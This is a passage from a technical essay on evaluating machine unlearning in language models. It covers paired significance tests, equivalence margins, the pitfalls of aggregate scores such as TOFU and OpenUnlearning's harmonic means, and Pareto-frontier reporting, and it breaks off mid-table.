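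Perplexity, where lower is normally better, can mislead badly when an evaluator computes it on the model's own answers, because endless repetition is very predictable and so gets a low score. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 1.28 on the keep set for a model trained with one variant of gradient ascent, compared with 7.46 for the original model. The trained model had retained none of the knowledge tested and scored 1.00 for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

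A more sensitive approach compares everything the two models might answer. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose a distance named FADE. For each question, they draw 100 answers from each model and calculate how probable both models find them:

FADE = average of log(p_A / p_B) over answers from A + average of log(p_B / p_A) over answers from B.

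Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that models A and B assign to an answer. The distance is zero if the two models behave identically and has no upper limit. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.91 to the correct option of a four-option question before an intervention and 0.40 after it, with the rest spread evenly over the wrong options. Accuracy does not change, because the correct option is still the most probable, but the distance is about 1.39, and a further small disturbance might well change the answer.

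Cho and colleagues mainly studied removal, with a retrained model as the reference. In one test on image generators, two methods removed Van Gogh's style with success rates of 98% and 100%, as measured by a classifier. But when asked for the style, models that had never seen it drew brown and blue pictures with wavy backgrounds, consistently across training runs. The unlearned models' pictures had no such consistency. The same distance can be measured on keep sets, where the reference can also be the original model. It is best used to flag changes for someone to inspect, because it increases with a harmless change of wording as well as with a lost fact.

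### Sampling error and paired comparison

A keep set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. With N independent questions and a true accuracy of a, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/N). The standard error of a before-and-after difference is larger than this if the two runs use separate questions. Using the same questions in both runs usually makes it much smaller.

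*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the fall in accuracy and its standard error for compressed models, which are supposed to behave like the original on every input. Let N be the number of questions, b the number that only the original model answers correctly, and c the number that only the changed model does. The fall in accuracy is (b − c)/N. If the two models are equally accurate, its standard error is √(f/N), where f is the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly. The table assumes an accuracy of 0.50 and f = 0.10, which Kübler and colleagues regard as typical.

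| Questions | Error of one score | Error of the difference, separate questions | Error of the difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.010 |

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after an intervention, losing 60 correct answers and gaining 40, a net fall of two points. Treating the two scores as separate samples overstates the standard error about 2.2 times and makes the fall smaller than one standard error. The paired test, a version of McNemar's test, uses only the 100 answers that changed and calculates the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. That probability is about 0.03, so the fall is probably real.

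Paraphrases add less information than new questions. Singh and colleagues averaged 700 responses on one keep set, but these came from seven phrasings of 100 questions, and a model that has lost a fact will tend to fail on all seven. The margin of error should therefore be based on the 100 questions. Some answers also change without any intervention, because rounding errors can vary between machines or batches. Running the original model twice shows how many answers change this way.

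Both runs also need the same scoring rule. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 0.232 to 0.566. An intervention that only changes how a model formats its answers could produce an apparent loss of that size.

### Why "no significant drop" does not show preservation

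When a set has few questions, a significance test can miss even heavy damage. The original Llama model answers 11 of SUITE's 25 tier 0 evaluation questions correctly. If an intervention made five of these answers wrong and corrected one other, accuracy would fall from 44% to 28%, a loss of more than a third of the original score. The paired test would give a probability of 0.11, which most researchers would report as not significant.

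To show preservation, the evaluator has to set a margin m in advance, the largest tolerable change, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a loss of at least m and the other against a gain of at least m. Passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between −m and +m. An evaluator who would accept an improvement of any size needs only the test against a loss.

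Singh calculates how many questions this takes. For each of the two tests to have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the number is

n = f · ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)².

On MMLU, compressed models typically differ from their originals on 14% of questions. A margin of two points then requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of one point requires four times as many, 8,656. With that many questions, the chance of passing both tests is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% would take about 3,000 questions for the two-point margin. By Singh's formula, a tier of 25 questions could support a margin no tighter than about 19 points. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance.

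A drop can also be statistically significant and still tolerable. *NOLLI* (2026), a study of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models do equally well in both languages, with a margin of ten points. For four models, the paired test found a difference, but it was at most 4.8 points and therefore within the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin and reports the tightest one that the data support. For a before-and-after comparison, this is roughly

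|observed difference| + 1.645 × standard error.

In the example with 60 losses and 40 gains, the upper bound on the loss is 3.6 points. Reporting that there was probably a loss, and that it was probably smaller than 3.6 points, is more useful than reporting "significant" or "not significant".

Margins, like losses, should take the baseline into account. A two-point loss is about 2% of a score of 86% but almost 6% of a score of 36%. Margins should also depend on the intended use. A space museum would want a narrow margin on shuttle questions, while a bank could accept a wide one. Anyone who claims preservation on several sets must show that the intervention passes the test on each. With five independent sets and an 80% chance of passing on each, a harmless intervention would pass all five only about a third of the time, so each set has to be larger than it would if used alone.

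### The worst of several noisy sets

Evaluators often single out the keep set with the lowest retention. This is sensible if the concern is hidden damage, but the lowest measured value tends to be lower than the true one. Suppose an intervention has a true retention of 0.90 on each of five independent sets, and each set has 100 questions that the original model answered correctly. Each measured retention then has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/100) = 0.03. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.16 standard errors below their mean, so the expected minimum is

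0.90 − 1.16 × 0.03 ≈ 0.865.

The evaluator would report an average worst-set loss of 13.5%, although the true loss is 10% on every set. The expected worst-set loss rises to about 17% with 25 questions per set, and to about 15% with ten sets of 100 questions. An intervention can therefore look worse just because the evaluator used more sets or smaller ones, so worst-set losses are comparable only between evaluations that use the same sets.

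Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in fairness research, where analysts compare a model's accuracy across groups of people. Measures based on the best and worst groups exaggerate the differences, especially if some groups are small. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't fix this because each new sample adds its own noise.

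One remedy, from *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), is to choose the worst group using some of the data and measure it using the rest. The evaluator could split each keep set's questions into five parts, find the worst set using four of them, and measure that set's retention on the fifth. Repeating this with each part left out in turn and averaging the results would give 0.90 in the example, apart from random error. If the sets truly differ, this procedure will sometimes pick the wrong one, which makes its estimate slightly too high on average. Larger sets reduce both this bias and the random error.

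## What does a single score decide, and what does it hide?

An evaluator with five keep sets gets five retentions, each with its own margin of error. A developer choosing between two models must weigh these numbers against each other. An aggregate score does this by using a formula to combine all the results into one number, and the choice of formula can change which model wins.

### Four formulas and three interventions

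Let w₁ to wₖ be weights that add up to 1. If all k sets count equally, each weight is 1/k. The usual formulas are:

- Arithmetic mean: A = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ
- Geometric mean: G = R₁^w₁ × R₂^w₂ × … × Rₖ^wₖ
- Harmonic mean: H = 1 / (w₁/R₁ + w₂/R₂ + … + wₖ/Rₖ)
- Minimum: the smallest of R₁ to Rₖ

The four scores differ in how far a good result can make up for a bad one. In an arithmetic mean with equal weights, a point gained on one set offsets a point lost on another. In a geometric mean with equal weights, changes by the same factor offset each other, so a doubling on one set makes up for a halving on another. In a harmonic mean, a small change in Rᵢ counts in proportion to wᵢ/Rᵢ², which gives the most influence to sets where retention is already low. Both the geometric and the harmonic mean fall to zero if any retention does. The minimum depends only on the worst set. Unless all the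 retentions are equal, the minimum is the lowest of the four scores, followed by the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means.

The next table applies the formulas to P, Q and R, the three hypothetical interventions with the same target effect of 0.90. The last column divides T by the average loss, 1 − A.

| Intervention | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum | Effect / damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
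| P | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 4.1 |
| Q | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| R | 0.757 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 3.7 |

The arithmetic mean and the ratio rank P first, while the other three formulas rank it last. P scores 0.20 and 0.21 higher than Q on two sets and 0.35 lower on the adjacent set, so its total is slightly higher. In P's harmonic mean, a point on the adjacent set counts about six times as much as one on the general-ability set, since (0.99/0.40)² ≈ 6.1. Adding T as a fourth component would change the scores but not the order, because T is the same for all three.

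P's arithmetic lead of 0.02 would also be hard to confirm. With 100 previously correct questions per set, the standard error of that lead is about 0.03. The harmonic means of P and Q differ by 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.05.

### How the number of sets acts as a weight

Many general-ability benchmarks are available, and an evaluator may well add several to be thorough. Suppose they all measure much the same thing, so each intervention has the same retention on every one. The table shows the harmonic mean as the number of general-ability sets grows, while the adjacent and related-behavior sets stay at one each.

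| General-ability sets | P | Q | R | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.760 | 0.727 | Q |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.765 | 0.758 | Q |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.768 | 0.778 | R |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.770 | 0.792 | R |
| 5 | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 | P |

The models are the same in every row, but each ranks first in at least one. With four general-ability sets, P already scores higher than Q (0.79 against 0.77), and R is slightly ahead of both. The harmonic mean penalizes weak results much more than the arithmetic mean does, but it can't make up for a set's weight dropping from a third to a seventh. Ignoring the downward bias that each additional noisy set adds, the minimum would keep Q first in every row.

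One remedy is to average similar sets first and then combine the groups, but the result then depends on the grouping. The related-behavior set could reasonably be grouped with either the adjacent set or the general-ability set. With the adjacent set, the arithmetic mean of the two group averages is 0.83 for P and 0.77 for Q. With the general-ability set, it is 0.69 for P and 0.76 for Q.

The same thing happens inside a single set, where each kind of question counts in proportion to how often it occurs. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an unlearning method of the same name, reports how often each question type occurs in existing collections. Of the TOFU questions that the paper assigns to one of five types, 84.7% were "what" questions and 1.2% were "why" questions. A model could lose the ability to answer any of the "why" questions, and its average over these questions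 would fall by at most 1.2 points. The paper's own collection, 5WBench, has 1,000 questions of each type.

### How starting scores act as weights

A formula can combine retentions, or it can combine raw scores and divide by the original model's combined score afterwards. The second procedure adds another hidden weight. If bᵢ is the score on set i before the intervention, then with equal nominal weights

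H(after) / H(before) = (1/b₁ + … + 1/bₖ) / (1/(b₁R₁) + … + 1/(bₖRₖ)).

Dividing the harmonic mean of the new scores by the harmonic mean of the original scores gives a weighted harmonic mean of the retentions. Each set's weight is proportional to 1/bᵢ, where bᵢ is the original model's score on that set, so sets on which the original model did badly count more. With arithmetic means, the weights are proportional to bᵢ, so sets on which it did well count more. Only the geometric mean gives the same result whether we average the scores before dividing or average the retentions directly, because its weights don't depend on the original scores.

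The difference can be large. In Peleg and colleagues' NPO experiment, accuracy fell from 44% to 16% on shuttle questions and from 86% to 85% on general knowledge. Here are six single scores for that one model:

| Formula | Mean of the two retentions | Mean raw score after / before |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Geometric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic | 0.53 | 0.46 |

### Why effect divided by damage favors weak interventions

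Measuring selectivity as the ratio of effect to damage can favor an intervention that barely changes the target behavior. Suppose one intervention changes the target behavior by 5 points and loses 0.7 points on the keep sets, while another changes it by 60 points and loses 10. Their ratios are 7.1 and 6.0, so the first scores higher, because the ratio doesn't depend on how much of the intended change is still missing. If damage grows faster than the effect as strength increases, which is common, a developer who maximizes the ratio will keep turning the strength down.

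Small denominators also make the ratio unstable. Even with 1,000 questions answered before and after, the standard error of a loss is about one point, so a measured loss of 0.7 points could easily have been 1.7, which would cut the ratio from 7.1 to 2.9. It could also have been a gain, which would make the ratio negative. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiment, sorting the settings by the ratio of T to the loss on the other MATH problems would put the only harmless one last. That setting, the lowest learning rate, has a ratio of −1.7, while the next learning rate up has a ratio of 1.9 even though it did far more damage.

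When two interventions have the same T, the ratio adds nothing to the arithmetic mean loss because both rank them in the same order, as they did for P, Q and R.

### How TOFU and OpenUnlearning compute their scores

TOFU, released in 2024, tests whether a model can forget some of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. It uses one number, model utility, to summarize how well the model retains what it should keep. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a framework that combines several unlearning benchmarks, describes model utility as the harmonic mean of nine metrics. These are three measurements on each of three keep sets: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and facts about the world. The measurements are the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE overlap between the correct answer and the model's answer, and a "truth ratio", which compares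 the probabilities of correct and false answers. Each keep set therefore has a nominal weight of one third.

OpenUnlearning made model utility one part of a larger score. Writing HM for the harmonic mean with equal weights, the formulas are:

- Memorization = HM(four measures of how little target knowledge remains)
- Privacy = HM(four measures of how closely the model matches a retrained one under attack)
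- Utility = HM(model utility, fluency)
- Aggregate = HM(memorization, privacy, utility)

A high memorization score means the model has forgotten more. The privacy score uses attacks that try to infer from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. The fluency score comes from a classifier that detects gibberish in answers to questions about the target. OpenUnlearning divides the utility metrics by their values for the original model.

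A harmonic mean of harmonic means is itself a weighted harmonic mean, and the weights multiply down the levels. Model utility has a nominal weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Each of its three keep sets has a third of that, or 1/18, while each of the four attacks has 1/12, so one attack nominally counts for more than the entire keep set on world facts. If all the components were 1 and the three metrics on world facts then fell by half, the aggregate would drop only to 1/(1 + 1/18) ≈ 0.95. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a high score would require strong performance in every part. A collapse in one part does lower the score sharply, but with weights this small, a serious loss on one keep set can barely change it.

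### A ranking that turned upside down

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU and computed the aggregate score with and without privacy. The table shows five of the methods and a retrained model. GradDiff stands for gradient difference, and AltPO trains the model to give plausible false answers. The arithmetic means and the retrained model's two-part score are calculated from the published components.

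| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic, all three | Harmonic, no privacy | Arithmetic, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
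| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Leaving out privacy moves GradDiff from last to first among the eight methods and SimNPO from first to sixth. Keeping privacy but switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean moves GradDiff from last to second. The harmonic mean of three numbers can't exceed three times the smallest, so GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 limits its overall score to about 0.009, regardless of its other two scores.

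Here the full score has the better case. The memorization score keeps rising as a model's answers about the target become less accurate than those of a model that never saw it, and only the privacy part penalizes this. Without it, six of the eight methods beat the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal. (The paper prints 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but its memorization and utility scores give 0.47 when privacy is left out.)

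The choice of score also affects which version of each method is compared. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings per method and picked the best by the two-part score, which omits privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model that a developer would not normally have. Cai and colleagues followed the same procedure for their own method, which is designed to make a model forget without changing the loss on the keep data. In a sweep over seven values of one parameter, the two-part score chose a setting with a privacy score of 0.74 and a utility of 0.82. The three-part score would have chosen one with 0.98 and 0.73. Memorization was 0.38 in both, and the three-part scores were 0.58 and 0.60, so the aggregate differed by only 0.02 even though the first setting's privacy score was about a quarter lower.

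Equal aggregate scores can hide the same kind of difference. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OpenUnlearning score to test a new way of calculating weight updates. For one 3-billion-parameter model, their best variant and the retrained reference both scored 0.74, and they call the two indistinguishable under their metrics. But the variant scored higher on memorization (0.72 against 0.64) because it forgot more than the retrained model, and lower on privacy (0.85 against 1.00) because it was easier to tell apart from that model. These differences offset each other in the aggregate.

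Readers also can't safely compare aggregates across papers that follow the same protocol. The retrained reference for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scores 0.58 in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, 0.61 in Cai and colleagues' and 0.72 in Choi and colleagues'. Choi and colleagues' figure is higher than Dorna and colleagues' because their memorization score for the retrained model is 0.65 rather than 0.31, which outweighs a lower utility score (0.61 against 0.99).

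### Three formulas on the same results

Yagnik and colleagues scored their method MAAT and four simpler methods with three formulas. Each formula combines F, the percentage of target questions the model no longer answers, with K, the percentage of keep questions it still answers. One is the linear score F + K − 100, which always ranks methods in the same order as the arithmetic mean. The other two are the geometric and harmonic means. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on 5WBench, with scores calculated from the published averages.

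| Method | F | K | Linear | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 77.4 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Further training on keep data | 77.4 | 35.2 | 12.6 | 52.2 | 48.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 57.4 | 53.2 | 10.6 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 33.8 | 69.8 | 3.6 | 48.6 | 45.5 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 0.8 |

MAAT leads by a wide margin under every formula. It is at least as good as the middle three methods on both F and K, so no sensible formula could rank it below them. Second place goes to further training under the linear score but to plain gradient ascent under the other two. Yagnik and colleagues write that task-vector subtraction has a moderately positive linear score on this model and that the penalized version of gradient ascent has negative scores, but their averages give 0.2 and 3.6, respectively.

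On Gemma-3-4B, MAAT's first place depends on how much weight the score gives to retention. MAAT scored higher than further training on forgetting (64.0% against 51.4%) but lower on retention (61.8% against 70.4%). It ranks first under all three formulas when forgetting and retention count equally. In a weighted arithmetic mean, it would lose to further training if retention counted for 60% or more.

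An untouched model has F near 0 and K near 100, while a ruined one has F near 100 and K near 0. All three formulas score both at about zero, even though a company could keep using the untouched model and would have to discard the ruined one. A score that treats forgetting and retention symmetrically can't distinguish the two cases.

Adding more components to a score doesn't necessarily help. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for models that process both images and text, using the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness to attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tied for first with 0.647. With the harmonic mean instead, MIP-Editor stays first with 0.61, but gradient difference drops to fifth with 0.59 because its utility is lower.

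Plain gradient ascent shows the weakness of the arithmetic mean more clearly. It reduced utility from 0.421 to 0.066 and still scored 0.574 overall. Its robustness score was the best of all ten, probably because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it is hard to extract forgotten information from a model that can hardly answer anything. A method can therefore score well on two of the three components by damaging the model. The harmonic mean would be 0.17. Chen and colleagues warn that the rankings depend on the aggregation rule and advise reading the overall score alongside its components.

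### The case for a single number

A company can deploy only one version of a model, so whoever chooses it has to weigh one loss against another. Without a score, they do this in their head, where nobody else can check it. A published formula at least lets critics recalculate the result with other weights.

Tuning is an even more practical reason to use a single score. Dorna and colleagues had eight methods with 27 settings each, or 216 candidates, and sorting them automatically requires a rule. Competitions also need a ranking, and Dorna and colleagues took their way of ranking from a 2025 unlearning challenge.

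Those who accept the need for a single score often prefer the harmonic mean. Choi and colleagues argue that it penalizes methods that improve one aspect at the expense of another, which makes it a conservative measure of balance. It reveals the worst failures above. It ranks P below Q when each kind of set appears once, gives task-vector subtraction a score below 1 out of 100, and shows the failure of gradient ascent on the image-and-text models.

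The harmonic mean is much less reliable for moderate damage. An intervention with retentions of 0.51, 1.00 and 1.00 has a harmonic mean of 0.76, the same as Q's, even though it removed almost half of the adjacent knowledge. A few redundant benchmarks can also cancel the penalty on P, as the table with repeated general-ability sets showed.

In a second test, Choi and colleagues scored methods for removing knowledge about famous people with a different formula, the average improvement across three measures. With conventional weight updates, gradient difference scored 0.112 and NPO 0.100, although gradient difference lost 25 points on closely related knowledge and NPO lost seven. The harmonic mean of T and the two retentions would give the same order (0.83 against 0.75), because gradient difference removed 84% of the target knowledge and NPO only 53%. Whether the additional forgetting is worth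 18 more points of damage depends on the request, which neither formula takes into account.

### When a single score is legitimate

A single score is justified if its weights and scales follow from a stated use and the evaluator fixes them before seeing the results. Suppose that a company wants to know how many correct answers its users will lose. If qᵢ is the share of their questions that resemble keep set i, and bᵢ is the share of those that the original model answered correctly, the expected loss is

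L = q₁b₁(1 − R₁) + q₂b₂(1 − R₂) + … + qₖbₖ(1 − Rₖ).

This amounts to a weighted arithmetic mean, the formula that did worst in the examples above. It failed there because the weights were unrelated to any use and because it treated forgetting and retention as interchangeable. A count of lost answers should allow many small losses to outweigh one large one.

The space museum and the bank can each use a single score to choose among P, Q and R. This example assumes for simplicity that the original model was equally accurate on all three sets. If 70% of the museum's questions are about topics near the target, 10% involve related behavior and 20% are general, the weighted means are 0.57 for P, 0.76 for Q and 0.65 for R. For the bank, with shares of 1%, 9% and 90%, the means are 0.98, 0.78 and 0.86. The museum should therefore choose Q, and the bank should choose P.

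The evaluator can also calculate how much the weights would have to change to alter the decision. P beats Q whenever the adjacent set has less than about 36% of the weight, and loses to Q above 37.5%. Equal weights give the adjacent set 33%, so an evaluator who adopts them as a neutral default chooses P by a narrow margin. R cannot come first in an arithmetic mean under any weights, although it came first in the harmonic mean with three or four general-ability sets.

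Other uses call for other formulas. If a model must keep refusing harmful requests under several kinds of attack, and an attacker can pick the one that works best, the score should be the lowest refusal rate across those attacks. It is harder to find a use that calls for the harmonic mean. It would fit if users repeated each question until they got a correct answer and the evaluator wanted the average number of attempts, since a model that is right with probability a needs 1/a attempts on average. But a model that has lost a fact will usually fail every time, so in unlearning the harmonic mean is mostly a convention for discouraging imbalance between the scores.

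Fixing the formula in advance matters because an evaluator who has already seen the results for P, Q and R can make any of the three win by changing the number of benchmarks, and each version would look like standard practice. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model often can't know how much weight each benchmark should get, because the museum and the bank will both download it. Separate results are more useful to these users than any average, especially since some of them have a limit on a particular loss, and an average can't ensure that the model stays within it.

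## What does a Pareto report show, and what happens to it as sets are added?

A Pareto report lists the separate results and removes only those that no user would have a reason to choose. It needs no weights. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. In symbols, a dominates b if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every axis i, and aⱼ > bⱼ on at least one axis j.

The Pareto frontier consists of the results that no other result dominates. Here the axes are the target effect T and the retentions R₁ to Rₖ, and higher is better on all of them. In Yagnik and colleagues' comparison of five methods on Llama-3.2-3B, MAAT dominates three of the other four. Task-vector subtraction stays on the frontier because it caused the most forgetting, although it preserved almost none of the other answers. A method can therefore be on the frontier without being a good one.

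### Building the report

The evaluator begins with a strength sweep because a single setting shows only one of a method's trade-offs. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the three lowest learning rates all give frontier points. The setting at 7 × 10⁻⁶ dominates every higher one because they all have T = 1, but at 7 × 10⁻⁶ the model still solves a few keep problems. However, the sweep has no results between T = 0.51 and T = 1.00, where many developers would want to operate.

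*Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) uses a search that closes such gaps. Its method, SCALPEL, removes selected components from a model's activations with an adjustable strength α. The search starts by measuring one very weak and one very strong setting. It then repeatedly finds the two neighboring settings between which the probability of the target answers changes most, and tests their geometric midpoint, √(α₁α₂). Between strengths of 2 and 32, for example, it would test 8. The search prioritizes settings that give the target answers a probability between 0.05 and 0.70, so it uses few runs on models that have barely changed or have collapsed.

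The evaluator then repeats the sweep with several random seeds. Zehavi and colleagues ran the whole pipeline five times, including the fine-tuning of the original model. They interpolated each run's curve onto a common grid of target-answer probabilities and averaged retention at each grid point. Averaging at equal α would have mixed different target effects, because the same α can remove more in one run than in another.

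Next, each keep set gets its own axis. Many published trade-off plots don't do this. The main plots in *Neuralyzing the Trace* show the probability of the target answers against TOFU's model utility, which combines three keep sets, so two methods with the same utility may have damaged different sets. Zehavi and colleagues also used an aggregate earlier, during tuning, when they chose each method's configuration by a single margin, the average probability of the correct answers on two keep sets minus that on the target set. A configuration with a lower margin might have given a better curve at gentler strengths.

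Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, avoid this preselection. They compared their unlearning method PINT with six others and tried about 2,400 settings in total, which took roughly 2,000 hours of GPU time. Every setting could contribute to its method's frontier. But all settings on a benchmark used the same random seed. A frontier drawn from many single runs will include some lucky ones, and a method with more settings has more chances to get lucky. On one benchmark, Shkabrii and colleagues limited this advantage by giving every method nine runs.

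In the last step, the evaluator removes the dominated results, and what remains depends on which results were compared. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) claim "forget-retain Pareto optimality" for a method that teaches a model to refuse questions about the target. Their plot shows one point per training step for each method. The claim can mean only that none of the compared results dominates the new ones on the chosen axes. Another method, or an old method with different settings, could still dominate them.

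### Why R is on the frontier but wins no weighted sum

Since P, Q and R all have T = 0.90, only their retentions can separate them.

| Result | R₁, adjacent set | R₂, related-behavior set | R₃, general-ability set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| R | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Midpoint of P and Q | 0.575 | 0.85 | 0.885 |

Each of the three interventions beats each of the others on at least one set, so none dominates another and all three are on the frontier.

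The last row shows why R came first under no weighted arithmetic mean. The midpoint of P and Q beats R on every set, so its weighted mean is higher than R's whatever the weights. The midpoint's weighted mean is the average of P's and Q's, so at least one of P and Q scores at least as high as the midpoint and therefore higher than R. An operator could reach the midpoint on average by sending each question to P or Q at random. For unlearning this would be risky, because someone who repeats a question will eventually reach both models, and either might still give the answer.

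R does win if we require a retention of at least 0.50 on every set and then pick the result with the best general ability, a rule that many developers would find natural. P fails the requirement, and R beats Q by 0.87 to 0.78. The same method works for any frontier point. If we set minimum levels equal to the point's own values on all axes but one, it will be the best remaining result on the last axis, apart from exact ties. A weighted sum can miss such points, which is a good reason to publish the frontier and not only the winners under various weights.

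### A ruined model on the frontier

The same property lets very bad results onto the frontier, since some of the minimum levels that would select them are absurdly low. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. Its method, GraphSU, looks for training examples that could help a model reconstruct the target and weakens those too. The researchers measured leakage, the share of test prompts to which the model still gives an answer close in meaning to the forgotten one. The prompts include paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank sentences and questions that use another name for the same person. They measured retention by perplexity on the keep data. Lower is better on both axes.

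Nine methods had to remove whole answers about TOFU's invented authors from GPT-2 Medium, and four of them are on the frontier. The table lists these four by the highest perplexity a developer would accept.

| Highest perplexity allowed | Method with the least leakage | Leakage | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 to 1.28 | DPO | 99.9% | 1.24 |
| 1.29 to 3.26 | SELU | 92.9% | 1.29 |
| 3.27 to 79.10 | GraphSU | 46.8% | 3.27 |
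| 79.11 or more | GRU | 38.1% | 79.11 |

A perplexity of 79 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1.3%, compared with 31% at a perplexity of 3.27. The GRU model is close to useless on the keep data, but no other model dominates it because it leaks the least. DPO is also on the frontier because it preserved the keep data best, even though it removed almost nothing. In general, an untouched model stays on the frontier unless some intervention changes the target without any loss, and a destroyed model stays there unless another model also reaches T = 1.

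Floors address this problem by setting a minimum level that a result must reach on an axis before the evaluator considers it. For perplexity the floor is a cap, which Khan and colleagues set at 10. They describe this cap as a practical guardrail without universal validity, and they also tried other values. GraphSU had the least leakage under every cap from 5 to 50, in this task and in two others on TOFU. But its perplexity in the task of removing everything about a person was 4.94, so a cap of 4.9 would have excluded it and left a method with 96% leakage as the best choice.

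A cap that is strict for one model can exclude nothing on another. When Khan and colleagues repeated the removal of whole answers on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all nine methods had perplexities between 1.05 and 1.96, so a cap of 10 excluded none of them. A limit relative to the original model's perplexity would work better across models.

A floor on an average can also hide a failure on one set. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues built GraphSU's map of related examples with a small local model instead of GPT-4.1. Perplexity over three keep sets combined was 9.95, just within the cap, but on the set closest to the target it was 11.54. The F1 score on retained questions, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, also fell from 72.6% to 30.3%. Each keep set therefore needs its own floor, on a metric that reflects what users will notice.

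The choice of metric also affects which results dominate. Khan and colleagues compared GraphSU with a simpler version that unlearns only the listed target examples. When the task was to remove everything about a person, the simpler version was on the frontier because its perplexity was lower (4.40 against 4.94). But GraphSU would dominate it if retention were measured by F1, because the simpler version leaked far more and had lower F1 on all retained questions (37% against 59%), on distant ones (43% against 57%) and on nearby ones (35% against 46%). All these results come from one training run per method, so a difference of half a point in perplexity may not be stable.

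### Hypervolume and area under the frontier

A frontier is hard to rank, so researchers often reduce it to a number, such as the hypervolume. Each result forms a box that stretches from a fixed reference point to the result, and the hypervolume is the total volume (or area, with two axes) of the boxes, counting overlaps once. Hwang and Lim (2025), in *Controllable Machine Unlearning via Gradient Pivoting*, propose it for unlearning because it is higher for methods that give both good results and a wide choice of trade-offs.

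The choice of reference point can change which method ranks higher, even when the results stay the same. Suppose method X has a single result, with T = 0.95 and a retention of 0.60, and method Y has a single result, with T = 0.60 and a retention of 0.90. With the reference point at zero on both axes, X covers an area of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and Y covers 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so X ranks higher. If the retention axis starts at 0.25 instead, for example because guessing would give that much, X covers 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33 and Y covers 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, so Y ranks higher.

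Multiplying an axis by a constant changes all volumes by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Moving its zero, capping it or taking logarithms can change the order. Shkabrii and colleagues make several such choices for their area under the frontier. They scale forgetting from 0 for the original model to 1 for the desired level, which is the level of a retrained model if one exists. They measure utility as a fraction of the original model's, and subtract the chance score when the test is MMLU. They cap both axes at 1, so forgetting beyond the desired level doesn't increase the area. The area is 1 if a method reaches that level without losing utility and 0 if it forgets nothing.

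These are sensible choices, and PINT has the largest average area, 0.95, compared with at most 0.90 for the other methods. But Shkabrii and colleagues did not test other reference points, so it is unclear how much PINT's lead depends on this one. In one chart they also rescale the areas on every benchmark so that the best method gets 1 and the worst 0. This makes small differences easier to see, but averaging the rescaled areas can reverse the ranking of two methods, as in this invented example.

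| Method | Area on benchmark 1 | Area on benchmark 2 | Mean area | Mean after rescaling |
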